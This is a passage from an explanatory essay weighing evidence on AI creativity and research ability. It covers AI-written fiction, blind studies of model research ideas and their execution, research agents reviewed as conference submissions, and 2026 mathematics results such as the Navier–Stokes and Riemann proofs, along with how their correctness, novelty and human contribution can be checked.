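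The stricter reading has another odd result. If researchers discovered next year how a model wrote a certain poem, the model would no longer pass with that poem, even though the poem hadn't changed. The Lovelace Test measures how much the makers know, which helps rule out a poem they secretly put there themselves. It can't show that the output is new or any good.

### Who makes the choices?

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in The New Yorker in 2024 that art comes from making many choices. Someone who writes a story makes a choice with nearly every word, while someone who types a short prompt makes very few and leaves the rest to the model. Chiang thinks the model fills them in by averaging the choices other writers have made or by imitating a particular style.

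This is a good argument against a person who types one sentence and claims to have written a novel. Chiang accepts that someone could make art with such a tool by making enough choices, for example through long, detailed revision. His argument therefore supports disclosing the prompt, the selection and the edits, because they show what the person chose.

It doesn't follow that the model's part of the work is bland. Readers can check that by looking at the output. The many river metaphors support Chiang's view that the model is averaging. The passages that experts preferred from a model trained on one author's books are harder to explain that way, though they were certainly imitations.

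Claude chose in a weak sense when it picked out possible rhymes before it began the second line of its couplet. Chiang might say that a model doesn't really choose, because it isn't trying to tell anyone anything. That is right if choosing requires an intention to communicate, but whether models have intentions is a separate question from whether they can write a good line.

### The Beatles and the refresh button

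Aaronson doubts whether an AI would have thought of "A Day in the Life", and relates this to Schopenhauer's remark that talent hits a target no one else can hit, while genius hits a target no one else can see.

One possible test is to train a model only on work from before a certain date and look for anything in its output that anticipates what came later. With fiction, this would be fairer than asking a current model to invent modernism, which it has read about. But the test would count only the directions that people actually took. If the model proposed a style that nobody adopted, we wouldn't know whether it was a missed opportunity or a mistake.

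Aaronson himself thinks luck had a lot to do with Shakespeare's influence. Shakespeare may have been the first sufficiently talented person to arrive when professional theatre was beginning, which let him shape what later audiences wanted. If so, changing an art form depends on whether other people follow as well as on the artist's ability. That no model has changed an art form is therefore only weak evidence that no model could produce work worth following.

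Aaronson also argues that an AI never commits to anything, since the user can always click refresh for another version. If a person picks one version and presents it to the world, he thinks we might say that the person made the "executive decision" and the AI gave technical assistance.

He admits that this is unfair to the AI, which would look more like a genius if we didn't see the other versions of its work. If we could rewind John Lennon to the same morning a thousand times and he wrote a different good song each time, we might treasure each song less, but we would think more highly of his ability. Being able to regenerate a work makes it less scarce, and perhaps makes people less likely to want to display it, but it isn't evidence against the ability to make it.

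Aaronson's complaint also conflicts with the complaint about sameness. If refreshing the page gives a thousand different and equally good works, the model has the variety that Jiang and colleagues found missing. If 900 of those works use the same idea, such as a river, the model is committed to an idea after all, but nobody would call that idea the model's own.

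## What do research and mathematics show about open-ended ability?

The opinions of good readers are the best available evidence of how good a story is. Research and mathematics are just as open-ended, since nobody can list the good answers in advance, but people can check opinions about them against other evidence. A researcher can try an idea and see whether it works, and a mathematician or a computer program can check a proof step by step.

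### Trying out the ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford compared research ideas from a language model with ideas from experts. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, to write ideas and to rate both sets without knowing where each idea came from. The raters judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' and slightly less feasible.

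Nobody had tried the ideas when reviewers rated them, so a reviewer who called one effective was predicting how the experiments would turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested these predictions by having 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's, which came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher received an idea at random, without its author's name, and could change details such as the choice of data but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper about it. Another 58 experts then rated the papers blind. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

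| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. It is less certain that the model's ideas ended up worse. If every review counts separately, the human ideas finished clearly ahead on everything except novelty. But four or five people reviewed each project, and their scores all depend on how that one project went. If each project counts only once, the final differences could easily be due to chance.

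Poorer work by the people who carried out the model's ideas is unlikely to explain the drop. They spent less time on their projects, an average of 94 hours against 113 for the other group, but reviewers rated the two groups almost identically for code quality and for how faithfully the projects followed the ideas.

Scores before and after the work were only weakly related in most cases. Among the model's ideas, those that had seemed most exciting tended to do worse. An experiment that stops at the first set of ratings therefore measures how well a model can write a convincing proposal. That is a real ability, but it isn't what people mean when they ask whether a model can do research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a newer model might propose better ideas, but a tester would have to try them to find out.

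### Giving a model the whole project

People ran the experiments in that study, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left the whole job to agents. An agent is a program in which a model works towards a goal over many steps, running code and reading the results.

One way to judge an agent's research is to submit its paper to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote it. But a developer can submit many papers and mention only the acceptances. Reviewers also disagree a lot. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

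Kirgis and colleagues instead found two teams with papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. They gave an agent each team's research question without the paper, so it couldn't look up the answer or remember it from training. One question was about the personas language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The teams then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

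Both teams rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, though. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents started with hypotheses much like the teams' own, then abandoned the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy.

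The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been biased. But the agents could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it made many of the same criticisms and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

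This doesn't show that an AI reviewer could replace the experts. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models' reviews focus on technical validity and emphasise novelty less than experts' reviews do. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't tell whether their AI reviewer would have recognised a good paper, because none of the papers it reviewed was good.

A bigger gap in the study is that no person attempted the same task. The teams had worked on their questions for months, and a good doctoral student with six days might have written something equally weak. Lack of time probably isn't the whole explanation, since both agents finished with more than half of their model budget left. The study covered only two questions, plus a repeat of one using GPT-5.6 Sol that went much the same way, so it is better evidence about where these agents went wrong than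 about how often agents fail at research.

### Ten problems that someone had already solved

Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a reviewer's feelings about AI should matter less in mathematics. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them.

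Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. When his site lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

Exposing the mistake took someone who knew how the list worked. Checking those proofs more carefully would not have exposed it, because a proof can be correct even if it was already published. Finding existing papers isn't the ability that Weil announced, but GPT-5 had still done something useful, since relevant papers can be hard to find when authors use different terms. The mathematician Terence Tao considers this kind of search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

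If no proof of a theorem has been published, a model can't have memorised one, unless an unpublished draft got into its training data. A correct proof of an open problem is therefore less likely to result from contamination than a correct answer to a test question with the names changed. The model may still have relied on familiar techniques, as most mathematicians do.

When a company announces that a model has proved something, there are at least five separate questions to ask.

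| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | A proof-checking program, once people have confirmed that it checked the right statement |
| Is it new to the field? | A search of the literature by people who know the subject |
| Is it important? | Experts' judgement, and what others later do with it |
| How much did people help? | The full prompts and records, and attempts by outsiders to repeat the result |
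| How often does this work, and at what cost? | A count of all the attempts, including the failures |

### Problems with and without a known answer

First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consists of ten research-level problems set by experts in their own fields. At least two had been open for years before the experts solved them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review, so the company's own opinion isn't enough to show that they are correct.

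Judges who have already solved a problem are well placed to spot a bad argument, but solving that problem can't show that a model can go beyond what mathematicians have done. Testing that requires problems nobody has solved. Epoch AI has assembled a set of these, called FrontierMath Erdős. It distinguishes what models solve under a fixed budget from what they solve across all attempts, where even an unreliable model can do well.

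Announcements usually leave out the failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems, which an internal model produced in the summer of 2026. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) understood that each result cost less than $2,000, but pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If each attempt cost $2,000 and the model solved one problem in 20, each solution would cost $40,000 on average. That might still be cheap, but the model would be much less reliable than a reader might assume from the ten successes alone.

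### What a proof checker can settle

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a far more famous result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the speed can grow without limit when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force, but the proof didn't show whether the same thing can happen without one.

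OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean users write a statement and every step of its proof as code, and a program rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came first.

Lean can't check whether the statement is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers, a famous open problem, but types "whole numbers" instead of "prime numbers". Lean will accept a very short proof that is correct but doesn't establish anything about primes. Before anyone relies on the result, a person who understands the problem has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though not necessarily the proof.

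Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe that the Navier–Stokes proof is correct. The Clay Institute said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's prize rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

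### How much did people contribute?

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show who found it. In OpenAI's account, people made several decisions that a research director would normally make. They chose the problems and told different groups of agents to try different versions. When one group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from other problems and gave them the new solution. They also used another AI tool to pass useful findings between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars.

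OpenAI doesn't mention any step of the proof that came from a person, so the proof is good evidence of what this system can do. It isn't evidence that one copy of the model could do the same for an ordinary user, or that the system would have chosen this problem without direction.

Other people may have contributed without meaning to. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They had been working on closely related problems for nearly a year and kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on those drafts.

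OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. At first it also said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Outsiders would need access to OpenAI's records to confirm this. If the drafts had been in the training data, the proof would still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that the model could have found the main ideas without them. Even the rumour may have helped, because people will put more effort into a problem if they believe someone has just solved it.

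A similar dispute has arisen in biology. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* that Anthropic credited Claude with a part in the discovery. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The enzyme system could be real even if Claude deserves less credit for finding it. The full conversations would show what the group told Claude and what Claude added.

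### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed roughly how many problems the model had tried. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model tried about 4,000, and that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

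If each family answers one of those problems, and all are right, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. If the failures took as long as the successes, the model used about 32 hours of computing per family, not three. Both numbers are rough. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved other problems too. We also can't compare 9% with a mathematician's success rate, because mathematicians choose problems they have some hope of solving.

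A day after publishing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. For the rest, readers have to rely on experts, who have so far examined only a small part. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had been through Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

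Experts could estimate the error rate by picking 60 of the unformalised manuscripts at random and checking them thoroughly. If they found no serious error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the rest had one. The 17 corrections and withdrawals don't give the error rate, because they include only the errors that somebody happened to notice.

OpenAI says that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, which would mean far less human help than with Navier–Stokes. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company didn't release the prompts, although its own advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing them. Sutherland thinks people should treat the claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to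 solve. Unlike a percentage, a list of failures would show whether they have something in common.

### Who has checked the later proofs?

Three more results followed in the autumn, and outsiders confirmed for two of them that the Lean code stated the right problem. On 26 October, OpenAI announced progress on another Millennium problem, which concerns the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. Its model had proved that the theory is mathematically consistent, but had not proved the second half of the problem, about the masses of particles. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to confirm that the Lean statement matched the real problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they were satisfied on 10 November that it did, although they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which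 OpenAI had not yet released.

On 20 November, Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He developed the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, with an internal version of Claude. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and separate programs then checked the proof. Sutherland and at least three other mathematicians also ran the check successfully, according to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*.

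Using Mathlib's version made it harder to cheat, even by accident, because Alpöge couldn't choose a convenient definition. Less famous theorems often have no ready-made statement, so someone has to write one and someone else has to read it.

On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced that a fluid's speed can grow without limit even when no outside force acts on it. Nobody can check a proof until all of it is available. One step in this paper depends on a file of numerical data that the pair hadn't released by late November, so nobody outside the team could verify the result then.

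Unlike the October manuscripts, if OpenAI describes them correctly, the Riemann proof is a joint achievement. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood. He says Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, some of which he couldn't yet explain. The proof shows that an expert and Claude together can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics. Anthropic could test how much depended on the expert by giving Claude other open problems of similar difficulty, some with a specialist choosing the approach and some without.

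### A correct proof that teaches little

A proof usually convinces other mathematicians that a theorem is true and shows them why, often with methods they can use elsewhere. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true without showing why, so mathematicians may now know that a result is true long before anyone understands it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper "doesn't teach us much" yet, although he thinks it could after serious rewriting. The writing in the 722 manuscripts also varies. One mathematician told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him, while another found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

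A proof that is hard to read is still a proof, so this doesn't count against the models' ability to prove theorems, only against the claim that they can already do everything a good mathematician does, which includes explaining a proof and knowing which questions are worth asking. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of the October problems itself, because they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of such specific questions. If it did, experts could judge its taste in problems by rating a mix of its questions and mathematicians' questions without knowing which were which.

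Importance takes longer to judge than correctness, and experts can value the same result for different reasons. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem about fundamental forces, called OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work. He also thought that people could have finished the work by the 1990s if more of them had pursued the methods of the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban, on which the proof builds. OpenAI says that its model's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős, published in May 2026, has already led to further work in mathematics and computer science. Readers can check this by seeing whether the later papers use the model's idea or only mention its result.
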